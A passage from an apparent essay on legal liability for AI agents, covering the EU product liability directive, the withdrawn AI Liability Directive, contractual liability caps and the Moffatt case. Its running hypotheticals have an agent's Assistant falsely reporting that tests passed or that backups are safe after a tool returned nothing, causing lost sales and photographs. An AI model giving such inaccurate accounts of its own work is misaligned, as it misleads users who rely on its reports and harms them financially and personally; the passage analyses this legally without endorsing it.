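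The directive makes the claimant's task easier in other ways. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. She doesn't have to explain how the model works internally, so she could win without establishing whether the predictor or the Assistant produced the false report.

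But the directive doesn't cover most of the harm in the running example. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the revenue a business loses when its website breaks. It probably wouldn't have covered the loss of Lemkin's database either, because the data was professional.

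A private user could be in a better position. Suppose she asks an agent to check the backup of her family photographs before it wipes her laptop. The backup program returns a blank, the Assistant reports that all the files are safe, and the photographs are lost. The directive could apply because she has lost private data. The company might object that a false report is only information, which is not a product according to the preamble. But the preamble's examples are items such as e-books and media files, and the claimant could reply that the product is the agent and the false report is evidence of its defect. Courts will have to decide between these arguments.

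English law offers less. Freshfields reports that the taskforce thinks strict product liability probably applies to AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing whether to change this.

### The proposal that the EU abandoned

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on fault. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the damage unless the defendant proved otherwise.

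In February 2025 the Commission signalled that it would probably drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October. A European business that loses revenue because of a false test report must therefore rely on its contract or on ordinary national negligence law, without the presumption that the proposal would have created.

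### How contracts move the cost

Between companies, the contract often matters more than any of these rules. Freshfields quotes the UK taskforce's view that contract will generally be the "primary basis" for dividing liability within an AI supply chain. A developer can promise that its model meets a certain standard, or state that it makes no such promise. It can cap what it will pay, and either company can agree to cover claims made against the other.

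Suppose an operator pays its customers $200,000 for losses caused by false test reports, and a court would attribute 60% of the fault to the developer. Without a contract, the operator might recover $120,000 from the developer. If their contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees of $30,000, the operator recovers only $30,000 and bears the remaining $170,000. The cap moves $90,000 of the cost to the operator without changing the developer's share of the fault.

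The contract between the two companies doesn't usually bind the user. Her own contract with the operator may limit what she can claim, but the EU directive prohibits such limits on the claims it covers. However, if a manufacturer builds a small company's software into a product and agrees in the contract not to seek repayment from that company, the agreement holds under the directive even if the software was defective.

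In *Moffatt*, Air Canada also tried to rely on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but didn't provide the relevant part. Rivers therefore rejected the defence without deciding whether such terms could have protected the airline.

### Who would pay in Case 3

Suppose the user in Case 3, where the test runner returned a blank, owns a small online shop. She releases the code and loses $40,000 in sales because the checkout no longer works.

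Her first claim would be against the operator, under their contract. If the contract doesn't settle the matter, she could allege negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, because the report was untrue and she lost money by relying on it. The parties would then argue about whether the operator took reasonable care, which depends largely on the foreseeability and control tests. They would also argue about whether it was reasonable for her to trust the report. If she had written the faulty test runner herself, or ignored a warning on the screen, a court might reduce her damages.

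Her claim against the developer would be harder to win, because she may have no contract with it. In California, neither company could defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but each could blame the other. In the EU, both might be liable for a defective product even if they were not at fault, but not for her lost sales.

Liability may therefore not match blame. An operator that knew about silent tool failures and ignored them might owe her only $20 if the contract limits her claim to one month's subscription. In the example of the lost photographs, a company could owe the full value of the loss even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.
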